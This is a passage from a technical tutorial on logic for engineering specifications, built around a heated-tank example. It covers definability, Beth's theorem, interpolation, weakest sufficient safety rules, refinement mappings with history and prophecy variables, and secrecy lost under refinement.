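2. W′ proves neither σ(φ) nor σ(¬φ) for any open question φ on the list;
3. W′ proves S′ ↔ σ(S).

The engineers can find the facts by starting from the guarantees that the operators use. Deriving On → (Low ∨ Ok) from the tank's rule requires only one fact from W, Low ∨ Ok ∨ High. If W′ proves that fact's translation and S′ is equivalent to σ(S), then W′ and S′ together prove the translated guarantee. In first-order logic, the engineers also need to meet the obligations for sorts, constants and functions.

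The list of open questions should normally include S itself, so that a case like the interlock fails the test. It should also include actions the operators need, such as heating at an ok temperature. An inconsistent W′ settles every question, so it fails unless the list is empty.

Logicians also restrict conservativity to classes of sentences, and the choice of class matters a lot. Enayat mentions Solomon Feferman's proof that adding the sentence "PA is inconsistent" to PA yields no new theorems of the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check whether a given number has P. Someone who cared only about theorems of that form would find the addition harmless, even though the added sentence is false if PA is consistent.

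The lists determine how strict the test is. If they contain all the theorems of W and all the questions that W leaves open, σ has to be a faithful interpretation of W in W′. The table below uses much shorter lists, with one fact, Low ∨ Ok ∨ High, and two open questions, ¬(High ∧ On) and Ok ∧ On. In every row with two sensors except the last, "high" means that either sensor is high.

| Change to the tank | Facts hold | Questions stay open | Rules equivalent |
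|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors; new rule bans heating if either is high | yes | yes | yes |
| Move to a heated hall | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensor can fail to report; same rule | **no** | yes | yes |
| Interlock added to the world model; same rule | yes | **no** | yes |
| Two sensors; new rule also requires On → WallLow | yes | yes | **no** |
| Two sensors; "high" means wall high; new rule is σ(S) | yes | yes | yes |

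The heated hall passes because nobody listed Low as a question that had to stay open. The engineers could repair the translation for the sensor that can fail by treating a missing reading as high, so that High becomes ¬Low ∧ ¬Ok. The fact would then hold, but σ(S) would ban heating without a reading, so they would also have to change the rule.

The requirement On → WallLow passed the conservativity check in the previous section, but comparing the rules directly catches it, because σ(S) holds and S′ does not when both sensors read ok and the heater is on. If the engineers had instead put the requirement into W′ as an assumption about the plant, all three parts of the test would have passed.

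The last row also passes, although the heater may run while the core is too hot. When the engineers define S′ as σ(S), W′ proves the equivalence automatically, so S′ is only right if σ is. The third part is more informative if someone writes S′ without consulting σ. An engineer who wrote "no heating while either sensor reads high" would find that W′ does not prove this equivalent to ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), and would trace the disagreement to the translation of High.

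## Old concepts that the new vocabulary cannot define

Sometimes no formula in the new vocabulary has the meaning of an old symbol, because the new equipment does not measure what the old rule was about. An example is the 12-state tank from the alarm example without its alarm. The tank's wall is never hotter than its core. Its world model is W, and its safety rule S is ¬(CoreHigh ∧ On), which forbids three states. Then the core sensor wears out and the operators decide not to replace it. The new vocabulary contains only WallLow, WallOk, WallHigh and On, and the new tank has six states.

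An interpretation still exists, because mapping each core symbol to the matching wall symbol turns every axiom of W into a theorem about the wall. But the rule becomes ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), which is too weak, as it was in the alarm example. The proof obligations can't detect this, because the new world model contains nothing about the core. The old world model W describes both sensors, so we can check whether it proves that some formula about the wall and the heater is equivalent to CoreHigh.

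### Explicit and implicit definitions

Let T be a theory, R one of its symbols and τ a set of its other symbols. There are two ways to make precise the idea that τ is enough to express R, which ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, state as follows:

- An **explicit definition** of R in terms of τ is a formula φ that contains only symbols from τ and that T proves equivalent to R.
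- T **implicitly defines** R in terms of τ if any two models of T that have the same individuals and agree on every symbol in τ also agree on R.

If a formula φ explicitly defines R in terms of τ, then R is also implicitly defined, since φ has the same value in any two models that agree on τ. Two models of T that agree on τ but differ on R therefore prove that R has no explicit definition in terms of τ. The logician Alessandro Padoa presented this test for undefinability in 1900.

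For the tank, two states are enough:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | ok | ok |
| Heater | on | on |
| Core | high | ok |
| CoreHigh | true | false |
| Old rule S | violated | satisfied |

Every formula about the wall and the heater has the same truth value in both states, so none of them can be equivalent to CoreHigh or to S.

A rule can be expressible in the new vocabulary even when one of its symbols is not definable there, so it is worth testing the rule as well as its symbols. Suppose the old rule had banned heating only when both sensors were high, ¬(CoreHigh ∧ WallHigh ∧ On). W proves that the core is high whenever the wall is, so this rule is equivalent to ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), although CoreHigh is still undefinable.

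Whether an old concept can be defined also depends on which symbols remain. If the engineers dropped CoreHigh but kept CoreLow and CoreOk, they could still define CoreHigh as ¬CoreLow ∧ ¬CoreOk.

In this example the new vocabulary is part of the old one, so W covers both. If a pressure gauge had replaced the core sensor, the engineers would first have to write a theory that contains both vocabularies and relates pressure to core temperature. They would then apply Padoa's method to that theory, and a mistake in the theory could make CoreHigh look definable when it is not.

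### Beth's theorem

In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, if no such pair of models exists, so that T implicitly defines R, then T also has an explicit definition of R. According to *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026), he arrived at the theorem by thinking about Padoa's method in the foundations of geometry. Beth's original version covers the case where τ contains every symbol except R. The tank example loses three core symbols together, so it needs the "projective" version, in which τ can be any set of symbols without R.

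The definition that the theorem promises can be hard to guess. In a plant with many tanks, let Three(x, y) mean that liquid can flow from tank x to tank y through exactly three pipes, counting a pipe again each time the liquid passes through it, and let Four and Five have the corresponding meanings. The new vocabulary keeps Three and Four but drops Five and the pipes themselves. Ten Cate and Comer leave it as an exercise to define Five, and one solution is

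Five(x, y) ↔ ∃z (Four(x, z) ∧ ∀w (Three(w, z) → Four(w, y))).

If there is a five-pipe route from x to y, let z be the last tank before y. Any tank three pipes from z is four pipes from y, so the right-hand side holds. Conversely, suppose some z satisfies the right-hand side, and let w be the first tank after x on a four-pipe route from x to z. Since w is three pipes from z, it is four pipes from y, so x is five pipes from y.

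Three alone does not define Four. Suppose two plants have the same three tanks in a ring, but the pipes run clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. The plants agree on Three, because three pipes return the liquid to its starting tank in both, but they disagree on Four, because the fourth pipe takes it to a different tank in each.

A standard proof of Beth's theorem uses another result, the Craig interpolation theorem. Whenever a sentence A implies a sentence C, there is a sentence I, called an interpolant, such that A implies I, I implies C, and I contains only symbols that A and C share. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, give the argument for a single propositional formula T:

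1. Make a copy T\* of T by adding a star to every symbol outside τ. If T implicitly defines R, then T and T\* together imply R → R\*.
2. Rearrange this so that T ∧ R implies T\* → R\*. The two sides share only symbols from τ.
3. Take an interpolant I. It contains only symbols from τ, T implies R → I, and T\* implies I → R\*.
4. Remove the stars. T now implies I → R as well, so I is an explicit definition of R.

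### The closest rules on either side

S has no equivalent in the new vocabulary, so the engineers have to approximate it. *On strongest necessary and weakest sufficient conditions* (Lin, 2001) introduced two notions of a best approximation for propositional symbols. *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order Formulas* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 2001) extended them to arbitrary formulas and to first-order logic.

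A sentence ψ in the new vocabulary is a **sufficient condition** of S under W if W proves ψ → S. It is the **weakest sufficient condition** if W also proves that every other sufficient condition implies it, so it is the most permissive rule that guarantees S. A sentence ψ in the new vocabulary is a **necessary condition** of S under W if W proves S → ψ. It is the **strongest necessary condition** if W also proves that it implies every other necessary condition. The weakest sufficient condition and the strongest necessary condition are each unique up to equivalence under W.

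For each new state of the tank, we look at the core readings that W allows with it. The weakest sufficient condition permits the state if S holds for all of these readings, and the strongest necessary condition permits it if S holds for at least one.

| Wall | Heater | Possible core readings | Readings that satisfy S | Weakest sufficient condition | Strongest necessary condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
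| low | on | low, ok, high | low, ok | forbids | permits |
| ok | on | ok, high | ok | forbids | permits |
| high | on | high | none | forbids | forbids |
| low | off | low, ok, high | all | permits | permits |
| ok | off | ok, high | all | permits | permits |
| high | off | high | all | permits | permits |

The weakest sufficient condition is ¬On, "the heater is off", which forbids three states. The strongest necessary condition is ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), which forbids one. They differ on the first two rows. In each of these rows, one core reading satisfies S and another violates it while the wall and heater stay the same, which gives a pair for Padoa's method. In propositional logic, therefore, the two conditions coincide exactly when S is definable.

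A safety rule calls for the weakest sufficient condition, because anyone who relied on S needs the new rule to guarantee it. The strongest necessary condition, ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), does not guarantee S, because a controller that obeys it may heat the tank while the core is high, as long as the wall is not. It is still useful as the trigger for an alarm. Any controller that violates it also violates S, so the alarm would never sound falsely, although it would miss some violations.

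Two examples from Doherty and colleagues show the same difference. In the first, a robot has to get a package from location 1 to location 2, and the question is what must be true at the start to guarantee this. The weakest sufficient condition is that the robot is at location 1, holds the package and carries out the move. In the second, someone queries a database for people who are tall and strong, but the database has no term for "strong". If everyone strong is also sound, the strongest necessary condition is "tall and sound". Querying for that returns everyone wanted and perhaps some others, which is better for a search than missing people.

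### What the safe rule costs

The old rule allowed heating in three of the 12 old states, those in which the core is low or ok, but the new rule allows it in none. If the contents have to stay warm, the operators can no longer use the tank. ¬On is the most permissive rule about the wall and the heater that guarantees S, so no other such rule would help.

The cost falls if the engineers know more about the core. Let c be the core temperature and w the wall temperature in °C, with "high" meaning 80 °C or above, and suppose that tests have shown the core to be at most 15 °C hotter than the wall. The weakest sufficient condition is then

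∀c ((w ≤ c ∧ c ≤ w + 15) → (On → c < 80)),

which simplifies to On → w < 65. The heater may run while the wall is below 65 °C. The strongest necessary condition is On → w < 80, so from 65 °C up to 80 °C the wall reading does not settle whether heating is safe.

This is an ordinary safety margin derived from the world model. The derivation uses a fact about the core, so the engineers have to keep the old world model even though the core sensor is gone. If the core can be 20 °C hotter than the wall, the new rule allows heating at a wall temperature of 64 °C and a core temperature of 84 °C, which the old rule banned.

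Neither approximation requires exactly what S did. ¬On guarantees S but also bans heating in the three old states where it was safe. ¬(WallHigh ∧ On) bans nothing that S allowed but permits heating in two old states where the core is high.

The checks from earlier sections can even favour the wrong rule. Let W′ be the new world model, in which the wall gives exactly one reading. With the rule ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), W′ proves exactly the sentences about the wall and the heater that W and S proved, so nothing is lost or added in that vocabulary. With the rule ¬On, W′ proves a new sentence, ¬On, so the check for additions fails. An engineer who compared the two versions only in their shared vocabulary would therefore choose ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), which allows the core to overheat.

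### Forgetting and uniform interpolation

One can compute both approximations by forgetting the core. Forgetting a symbol in a theory means removing it while keeping all the consequences that don't mention it. In propositional logic, forgetting p in a formula φ gives

φ[p := true] ∨ φ[p := false],

where each part replaces p throughout. Doherty and colleagues write this as ∃p φ, since it is true when some value of p makes φ true. With q standing for all the core symbols, their formulas for the two conditions are:

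- strongest necessary condition: ∃q (W ∧ S)
- weakest sufficient condition: ∀q (W → S)

The second is the negation of ∃q (W ∧ ¬S), so forgetting is the only operation needed. *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary* (2023) shows that each of these conditions can in turn define a forgetting operator.

For a small system, one can do this by listing its states. Deleting the core reading from the nine old states that S accepts leaves five different states, which are the ones that the strongest necessary condition permits. Deleting it from the three states that violate S leaves "wall low, heater on", "wall ok, heater on" and "wall high, heater on", which are the ones that the weakest sufficient condition forbids.

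Logicians also call the result of forgetting a **uniform interpolant**. Unlike an ordinary interpolant, which depends on both sides of an implication, a uniform interpolant of φ for a vocabulary τ depends only on φ and τ. It follows from φ and implies every consequence of φ that shares no symbols with φ outside τ. The strongest necessary condition is therefore the uniform interpolant of W ∧ S for the new vocabulary.

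The new world model needs this treatment too. A rule should stay strict enough to guarantee S, but a world model consists of claims about the plant, and the engineers have grounds only for claims that W implies. Forgetting the core in W leaves the claim that the wall gives exactly one reading. A stronger W′ would contain unjustified assumptions.

### Where a best approximation may not exist

In propositional logic both conditions always exist, because there are only finitely many inequivalent sentences. A tool that accepts only some propositional sentences may be unable to express them. Many rule-based tools use Horn clauses, which have at most one conclusion. *On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments* (2015) points out that the strongest necessary condition of a symbol under a Horn theory is always expressible in Horn clauses, while the weakest sufficient condition may not be.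 For example, if Leak → Shutdown and Fire → Shutdown are the only axioms, the weakest sufficient condition of Shutdown is Leak ∨ Fire, which is not a Horn clause because it has two conclusions. Safety rules need the weakest sufficient condition, so this restriction affects them.

By Beth's theorem, first-order logic can define an old concept exactly whenever the new vocabulary determines it, but otherwise there may be no best approximation. Ten Cate and Comer give a sentence φ that is true exactly when < arranges all individuals in a line with no first or last member. The best approximation of φ without < would keep everything φ implies about the individuals alone, namely that there are at least two, at least three, and so on. No single first-order sentence without < follows from φ and implies all of these.

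Suppose the old rule is ¬φ. "There are at most five tanks" guarantees it, and so does the weaker "there are at most six tanks". This sequence never ends, so there is no weakest sufficient condition. Lin expected this difficulty and suggested reducing first-order problems to propositional ones, then trying to learn a first-order description from the results.

Doherty and colleagues instead identify a class of first-order formulas for which forgetting succeeds. The simplest case goes back to Wilhelm Ackermann. If a theory limits a predicate P only by ∀x (P(x) → G(x)), where G does not contain P, and P occurs only positively elsewhere, one can forget P by replacing it with G. One of their examples has two axioms, "if x is y's mother, then someone is y's father" and "every father is a parent". One can forget "father" by replacing it with "parent" in the first axiom, which gives "if x is y's mother,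 then someone is y's parent". For formulas of this kind, the length of the result grows at worst with about the square of the input's length.

Quantifiers can often be eliminated in theories of numbers, though not in first-order logic as a whole. The margin of 15 °C had a simple answer because every formula of linear arithmetic over the real numbers is equivalent to one without quantifiers. *On Symbol Elimination and Uniform Interpolation in Theory Extensions* (2025) cites a more general criterion for theories whose axioms are all universal statements. Such a theory has quantifier-free uniform interpolants exactly when it has a model completion, a companion theory in which quantifiers can always be eliminated.

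Results for modal logics, which describe possibility, knowledge or time, are mixed. *A proof-theoretic approach to uniform interpolation property of multi-agent modal logic* (Su, 2025) gives an algorithm for computing uniform interpolants in several multi-agent logics. *Six Proofs of Interpolation for the Modal Logic K* (2025) shows that uniform interpolants for the basic modal logic K need at most exponential size, and leaves open whether the same method works for basic tense logic, which describes the past and the future. *Uniform Interpolation of Basic Tense Logic* (2026) uses a different method and gives a condition on the underlying structures that guarantees uniform interpolants. Linear temporal logic, which is common in specifications, lacks even ordinary Craig interpolation, so a best approximation in it may not exist.

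Beth's theorem fails if we consider only finite plants. To show this, we can adapt a counterexample that ten Cate and Comer give for Craig interpolation. Suppose a relation divides the tanks into groups. If the symbol Even is true, every group has two tanks, and if it is false, one group has three and all the others have two. In a finite plant, the number of tanks determines whether Even is true, so no pair of finite plants exists for Padoa's method to find. But no first-order sentence that uses only = can express that the number of tanks is even. The pair that Beth's theorem guarantees consists of infinite plants. Failing to find a pair of finite plants therefore does not prove that a definition exists.

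Engineers choose decidable fragments of first-order logic so that a prover always gives an answer, but these fragments can have a similar problem. The two-variable fragment lacks Craig interpolation, and the smallest extension that has it is full first-order logic, which is undecidable. If a two-variable theory implicitly defines a symbol, that symbol still has an explicit first-order definition, but the definition may need more than two variables.

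### Computing definitions and approximations

For a propositional specification, a SAT solver (a program that looks for an assignment of truth values that satisfies a formula) can test definability with one query. The query combines W, a copy of W with every symbol starred except the wall and heater symbols, CoreHigh, and ¬CoreHigh\*. A satisfying assignment is a pair of states for Padoa's method. If there isn't one, CoreHigh is definable, and the solver's proof contains a definition.

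Kenneth McMillan's procedure extracts the definition from the solver's refutation. Suppose the old tank has an alarm that the new vocabulary omits, with the axioms WallHigh → Alarm, ¬(Alarm ∧ WallLow) and ¬(Alarm ∧ WallOk). The solver looks for two states with the same wall reading, one with Alarm true and the other with Alarm\* false. It finds none, because Alarm excludes a low or ok wall in the first state, so the wall must be high, while ¬Alarm\* excludes a high wall in the second.

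The procedure labels each clause of the first copy with the part that uses shared symbols, and each clause of the second copy with "true". It then follows the refutation step by step. When a step eliminates a symbol private to the first copy, such as Alarm, the procedure joins the two labels with "or", and otherwise it joins them with "and". The final label is

(WallLow ∨ WallOk ∨ WallHigh) ∧ ¬WallLow ∧ ¬WallOk,

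which is equivalent to WallHigh under W. According to *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), extraction adds only a linear overhead when the solver provides a suitable resolution proof.

The best approximations are harder to compute, because forgetting symbols one by one can double the formula each time. Forgetting 30 symbols can produce 2³⁰ copies, about a billion, before simplification. Koopmann and colleagues describe methods that are often more efficient in practice, but no known method keeps even ordinary interpolants below exponential size in all cases, and such a method may not exist.

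Program verification has been the main reason for building interpolation tools. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) explains how they help find loop invariants, which are facts that hold at each pass through a loop. A tool unrolls the loop a few times and computes an interpolant between the steps before a given point and the steps after it. This interpolant mentions only the variables available at that point and is a candidate for the invariant. These methods cover linear arithmetic as well as propositional logic, so they can handle temperatures in degrees. But an invariant only has to suffice for one proof, so a safety rule found this way may ban far more than the weakest sufficient rule would.

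Tools for full first-order logic are less developed. *Facets of the PIE Environment for Proving, Interpolating and Eliminating* (2020) describes a system that uses a prover to check whether a predicate is definable and then computes a definition by interpolation. Wernhard (2025), in *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning*, reports that the strongest provers, Vampire and E, do not output proofs in a fixed calculus in their most powerful configurations, so they can't directly supply the proofs that interpolation needs. Prover9 can, but its proving power dates from about 2009. For forgetting, Wernhard describes two algorithms from the 1990s, DLS and SCAN. Neither can succeed on every input, because some results of forgetting are not expressible in first-order logic, as Ackermann showed in 1935.

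A definition can also be much longer than the theory it comes from. Ten Cate and Comer cite Harvey Friedman's 1976 theorem that no computable function of the length of a first-order implication bounds the length of its shortest interpolant. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find a definition if the symbol is definable, but may run forever if it is not. Engineers can avoid both problems when they know how many tanks the plant has. They can then replace "every tank" with a conjunction that names each one, and "some tank" with a disjunction, which makes the specification propositional as long as its other quantities also have finitely many values.

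## Specifications about behaviour over time

The translations so far were checked one state at a time, but a world model often also describes which states can follow which. Suppose the old tank's temperature moves by at most one level per step, so it can't go from low to high without being ok in between. A controller can rely on this to ensure that the heater is never on at a high temperature. It starts with the heater off, and has it on in the next state only if the current temperature is low, which means the next temperature will be low or ok.

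Two sensors now replace one, and each still moves by at most one level per step. An engineer cautiously counts any disagreement between the sensors as "high". Low then means both sensors read low, Ok means both read ok, and High covers everything else. Exactly one of the three holds in each of the 18 states, so all the single-state obligations hold. But suppose both sensors read low, the heater comes on, and only the core sensor rises to ok. The sensors now disagree, so the translated temperature jumps from low to high while the heater is on, which violates the translated rule. Using the hotter of the two readings as the temperature is a better translation, because it never moves by more than one level if neither sensor does.

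### Safety and liveness properties

A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever. A specification over time defines which behaviours are allowed, so each of its models is a whole behaviour rather than a single state.

A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. "The heater is never on at a high temperature" is a safety property. A behaviour that violates it does so at a particular step, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "A hot tank eventually cools" is a liveness property, because however long the tank has been hot, it may still cool. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, make this precise:

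- For a safety property, every behaviour that violates it has a finite beginning that already shows the violation.
- For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it.

Every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

This use of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. The cooling rule may matter for people's safety, but it is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, since a tank that is still hot after ten steps has already violated "a hot tank cools within ten steps".

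### Refinement mappings and the clock

Abadi and Lamport describe a system by a state machine and a further condition, which usually expresses liveness. The state machine consists of a set of initial states and a set of permitted steps. Some variables are visible and others are internal. A detailed specification implements an abstract one if the abstract one allows every visible behaviour that the detailed one allows.

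Comparing infinite sequences directly is difficult, so engineers look for a refinement mapping, a function f from detailed states to abstract states that meets four conditions:

1. f leaves the visible part of each state unchanged.
2. f maps every initial state to an initial state.
3. f maps every detailed step to an abstract step or to no change.
4. f maps every allowed detailed behaviour to one that satisfies the abstract specification's further condition.

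The first three conditions concern only single states and pairs of states. The second ensures that the abstract behaviour starts correctly, and the third that it continues correctly at every step.

For example, a detailed clock keeps hours and minutes and starts at 12:00. The abstract clock keeps only the hour, which is also the only visible part of the detailed clock. The refinement mapping discards the minutes.

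| Detailed step | Its image under f | Abstract step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | 12 to 12 | no change |
| 12:58 to 12:59 | 12 to 12 | no change |
| 12:59 to 1:00 | 12 to 1 | the hour advances |

Of every 60 steps, 59 leave the hour unchanged. If the abstract specification required the hour to advance at every step, this clock could not refine it. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, call a step that changes none of a specification's variables a stuttering step. They write the hour clock as

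(hr = 12) ∧ □[hr′ = if hr = 12 then 1 else hr + 1]_hr

Here □ means "always", and hr′ is the value of hr in the next state. The subscript hr allows steps that leave hr unchanged. A specification of this form accepts or rejects a behaviour regardless of how many times each state repeats before the next change.

A clock that is stuck at 12 also satisfies this formula, because it takes only stuttering steps. It meets the first three conditions for a refinement mapping and fails the fourth only if the abstract specification requires the hour to keep advancing. Similarly, a controller that never does anything refines any state machine that can start in the controller's initial state.

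### Refinement as interpretation

A refinement mapping can also be written as a substitution. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, do this in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. They replace each internal variable of the abstract specification with an expression in the variables of the detailed one, then prove that the detailed specification implies the resulting formula. The substitution works like a theory interpretation that maps variables to terms. It translates abstract formulas into formulas about the detailed system, while the refinement mapping takes detailed states to abstract ones, as reducts do for models.

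The obligation for steps has to hold only in states that the system can reach. For example, Lamport and Merz describe a device that outputs the average of the numbers it has received. The abstract version stores their count and sum, while the detailed version stores the whole list. The obligation for an output step can't be proved for a list that contains the marker "ready" in place of a number, but no behaviour reaches such a state. The engineers therefore first prove an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state, and use it to prove the obligation.

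The first condition on a refinement mapping assumes that both specifications describe the visible state in the same terms. Abadi and Lamport mention a register whose initial value is −3 in one specification and the bits 1111100 in another. These bits represent −3 in ones' complement but −4 in two's complement, the more common way of writing negative numbers today. The engineers have to choose an interpretation before the proof begins, and the proof does not check their choice.

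### Recording the past

Sometimes one specification implements another but no refinement mapping exists. Lamport and Merz give the example of a server that receives numbers and reports whether each is the highest so far, the lowest so far, both or neither. One specification stores the set of all numbers received, and the other stores only the lowest and the highest. Both allow the same visible behaviours.

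The lowest and highest readings can be computed from the set, which gives a refinement mapping in one direction. There is no refinement mapping in the other direction, because the lowest and highest readings don't determine the rest of the set. If they are 20 and 60, for example, the set may or may not contain 40.

The solution is to give the second specification a history variable h that collects all the readings, and to map the set to h. This variable records the past for the proof, and nobody has to build it into the system.

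A history variable must not restrict the other variables. Lamport and Merz guarantee this by limiting what the engineer may write:

- One equation gives the initial value of h in terms of the other variables' initial values.
- For each kind of step, one equation gives the next value of h in terms of its current value and the other variables' values before and after the step.

Every original behaviour then has suitable values for h, so hiding h gives back the original specification. The addition is model-theoretically conservative, with behaviours as the models. If an engineer instead adds a variable that counts heating cycles and requires it to stay below 100, this requirement limits the heater by preventing the hundredth cycle.

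### Anticipating a choice

Other mappings fail because the abstract specification makes a choice earlier than it needs to. In an example adapted from Lamport and Merz, the tank's operator requests a heating cycle, which the controller runs later. Only the number of completed cycles is visible. In the abstract specification, a request stays pending until its cycle runs. The detailed specification also lets the operator cancel a pending request. Cancelling has no visible effect, so both specifications allow the same visible behaviours.

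If f maps a pending request to a pending request, a cancellation becomes a step that the abstract specification does not permit. If f maps it to "nothing pending", the controller later runs a cycle that nobody requested. To be correct, f would have to depend on whether the operator is going to cancel.

A prophecy variable p provides this information. Its value is "run" or "cancel", depending on which of the two steps will come next. The mapping counts a request as pending only if p is "run".

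| Detailed step | Value of p before the step | Abstract step |
|---|---|---|
| Request | run | request |
| Request | cancel | no change |
| Run | run | run |
| Cancel | cancel | no change |

The rule for adding p safely has three parts. Initially, p may have any possible value. A step that p predicts can occur only if the prediction is correct, and p may then take any possible value again. All other steps leave p unchanged.

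The possible values must also cover every step that p is meant to predict. If the engineers left out "cancel", the new specification would forbid cancellations. With both values available, one can fill in the correct predictions for any original behaviour, so hiding p gives back the original specification.

A prediction that can never come true does no harm, because it forces the behaviour to stop changing, which a specification without a liveness condition already allows. A liveness condition that forbids stopping excludes that behaviour but keeps the one with the correct predictions.

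Abadi and Lamport's original prophecy variables resemble history variables with time reversed. For each step, every prediction that may hold afterwards must be reachable from some prediction before the step. Each state must also have at least one possible prediction, but only finitely many.

The number of possible predictions must be finite. Suppose the heater may stop after any number of cycles or run forever, and p predicts how many cycles remain. Each cycle lowers p by one, so the heater must eventually stop, whatever number p starts from. Adding p therefore rules out the behaviour in which the heater never stops. If the heater could run at most nine cycles anyway, adding p would not rule out any behaviour.

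Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for realistic examples. Their newer prophecy variables can have infinitely many values, because each prediction concerns only the next step of a certain kind.

They apply the new method to an algorithm in which one process reads several registers while others write to them. The reader reads all the registers repeatedly until two successive passes agree. In the abstract specification, it reads them all at a single instant.

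Suppose a writer changes the first register just after the reader's second pass reads it. If nothing else changes, the two passes agree on the old value, so the instant must come before the write. If the second register also changes before the reader reaches it, the passes disagree. The reader continues and returns the new value of the first register, so the instant must come after the write. The mapping therefore depends on an event that has not happened yet.

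Lamport and Merz also use stuttering variables, which add steps that change only the variable itself. They help when the abstract specification takes more steps than the detailed one. For example, an hour clock implements an hour-and-minute clock with its minutes hidden, since both show the same hours. The refinement mapping needs 59 extra steps between changes of the hour, which a stuttering variable can count down.

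### The completeness theorem

Abadi and Lamport prove that these additions are enough for a large class of specifications. Suppose a detailed specification D implements an abstract specification A. One can then add a history variable to D, followed by a prophecy variable, and find a refinement mapping from the result to A, provided that:

- **D is machine closed.** Its further condition does not rule out any finite sequence of steps that its state machine can take.
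- **A has finite invisible nondeterminism.** Apart from repeated states, any finite part of a visible behaviour is compatible with only finitely many sequences of internal states.
- **A is internally continuous.** If A forbids a behaviour, one can tell from the visible part of the behaviour and a finite portion of the whole.

They show with examples why each assumption is needed. For example, if D's state machine permits every step and only its further condition restricts behaviour, auxiliary variables don't help, because they extend only the state machine.

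The second assumption fails if A includes a hidden choice, made at the start, of how many cycles the heater will run, with no upper limit. The prophecy variable would need infinitely many values to predict that number. The third fails if A has a hidden flag that records from the start whether the heater will ever stop. If the flag is set to "will stop" but the heater never does, no finite portion of the behaviour shows that the flag is wrong.

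For safety properties, engineers can always write the specifications so that all three assumptions hold.

Lamport and Merz also describe a version of the theorem without these assumptions, based on work by Wim Hesselink. It uses a prophecy constant, which has one value for the whole behaviour and can predict, for instance, whether the heater ever stops. This version requires only a sufficiently expressive language, but its proof encodes an entire behaviour in the constant. Lamport and Merz say that this defeats the purpose of refinement mappings, which were meant to avoid reasoning about whole behaviours.

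### Temporal theories and locality

Different people may specify different components of a plant. In *Temporal theories as modularisation units for concurrent system specification*, Fiadeiro and Maibaum write each component's specification as a theory in temporal logic and use theory morphisms to describe how the components interact.

Suppose the heater has a variable On and two actions, switch-on and switch-off, and a timer has an action expire. To make the timer start the heater, the designer maps expire and switch-on to the same action of the combined system, so the two always happen together.

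Someone who studies the heater alone would expect On to change only through the heater's two actions. The combined system has more actions, and one of them might change On directly. The locality condition prevents this by requiring that, at every step, either one of the component's own actions occurs or all its variables keep their values.

When the designer maps the heater into the combined system, the translated condition becomes a proof obligation. The condition fails if, for example, the timer has a test button that sets On without using switch-on. The designer can fix this by making the button trigger switch-on. The heater's theory, like the hour clock's, must allow steps in which only other parts of the system change.

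Fiadeiro and Maibaum use linear time, in which each behaviour is a single sequence. *Characterizing Locality (Encapsulation) with Bisimulation* investigates locality in branching time, where a state can have several possible futures. In *Some Institutional Requirements for Temporal Reasoning on Dynamic Reconfiguration*, Aguirre and Maibaum (2003) study the institutional properties of a temporal logic for systems whose components can change at run time.

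In Event-B, a machine describes a system by its variables and events, and it can refine at most one other machine. In superposition refinement, an event keeps everything in its abstract version and may add more. For example, an event that switches on the heater when the temperature is not high may also require the pump to be running. Data refinement changes the variables, as when two sensor readings replace one temperature.

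*Building Specifications in the Event-B Institution* (2021) expresses both kinds of refinement with specification-building operations that are available in any institution. It also uses a comorphism from first-order logic to Event-B, so one specification can combine parts written in each.

### Secrecy can be lost in a correct refinement

Some requirements compare several behaviours, and a correct refinement can violate them. Suppose the plant makes either recipe A or recipe B, and its owners want to keep the choice secret. Outsiders can see a lamp that is green or red. The recipe and the lamp colour stay fixed throughout each behaviour. The abstract specification allows either colour with either recipe, so the colour does not reveal the recipe. A programmer then writes a version that allows only two of the four behaviours.

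| Recipe | Lamp | Abstract specification | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | allows | allows |
| A | red | allows | forbids |
| B | green | allows | forbids |
| B | red | allows | allows |

Both remaining behaviours satisfy the abstract specification, so the refined version implements it by Abadi and Lamport's definition, even if the recipe counts as part of the state that the two specifications share. The refinement mapping leaves every state unchanged, but anyone who sees the lamp now knows the recipe.

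The secrecy requirement is that for every behaviour there is another with the same lamp colour and the other recipe. Refinement may violate this requirement by removing the other behaviour. Refinement preserves safety and liveness properties because they apply to each behaviour separately, so removing some behaviours can't make the rest violate them.

Refinement also preserves some requirements that compare behaviours. If the abstract specification guarantees that the lamp has the same colour in all behaviours, so does every refinement, because removing behaviours can't create two that differ. The owners could therefore protect the secret by fixing the lamp's colour in the abstract specification.

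Alternatively, they could keep both colours and check that every abstract behaviour still has a counterpart in the refined version. The programmer's version fails this check for additions because it proves that the lamp is red exactly when the recipe is B, which the abstract specification left open.

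## Proving and refuting conservativity

Engineers show that a translation loses nothing by proving a finite list of obligations. Showing that it adds nothing is harder, because conservativity is a claim about every sentence of the old vocabulary, or about every old model. A program can always decide conservativity for the tank example, but no program can decide it in every case for first-order logic.

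### What counts as evidence

Engineers can prove conservativity with a retraction or with a construction that expands every model of the old theory. The construction may involve arbitrary choices, so it can exist where a retraction does not.

To refute conservativity, the engineers can find an old sentence that is false in some old model but whose translation is provable in the new theory. For the panel that merges the heater's switch with the pump's, the sentence is On ↔ Pump, and the old model is the state in which the heater runs without the pump. They can also look for an old model that is not the reduct of any new model.

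| Evidence | Model-theoretic conservativity | Proof-theoretic conservativity |
|---|---|---|
| A retraction | proved | proved |
| A construction that expands every old model | proved | proved |
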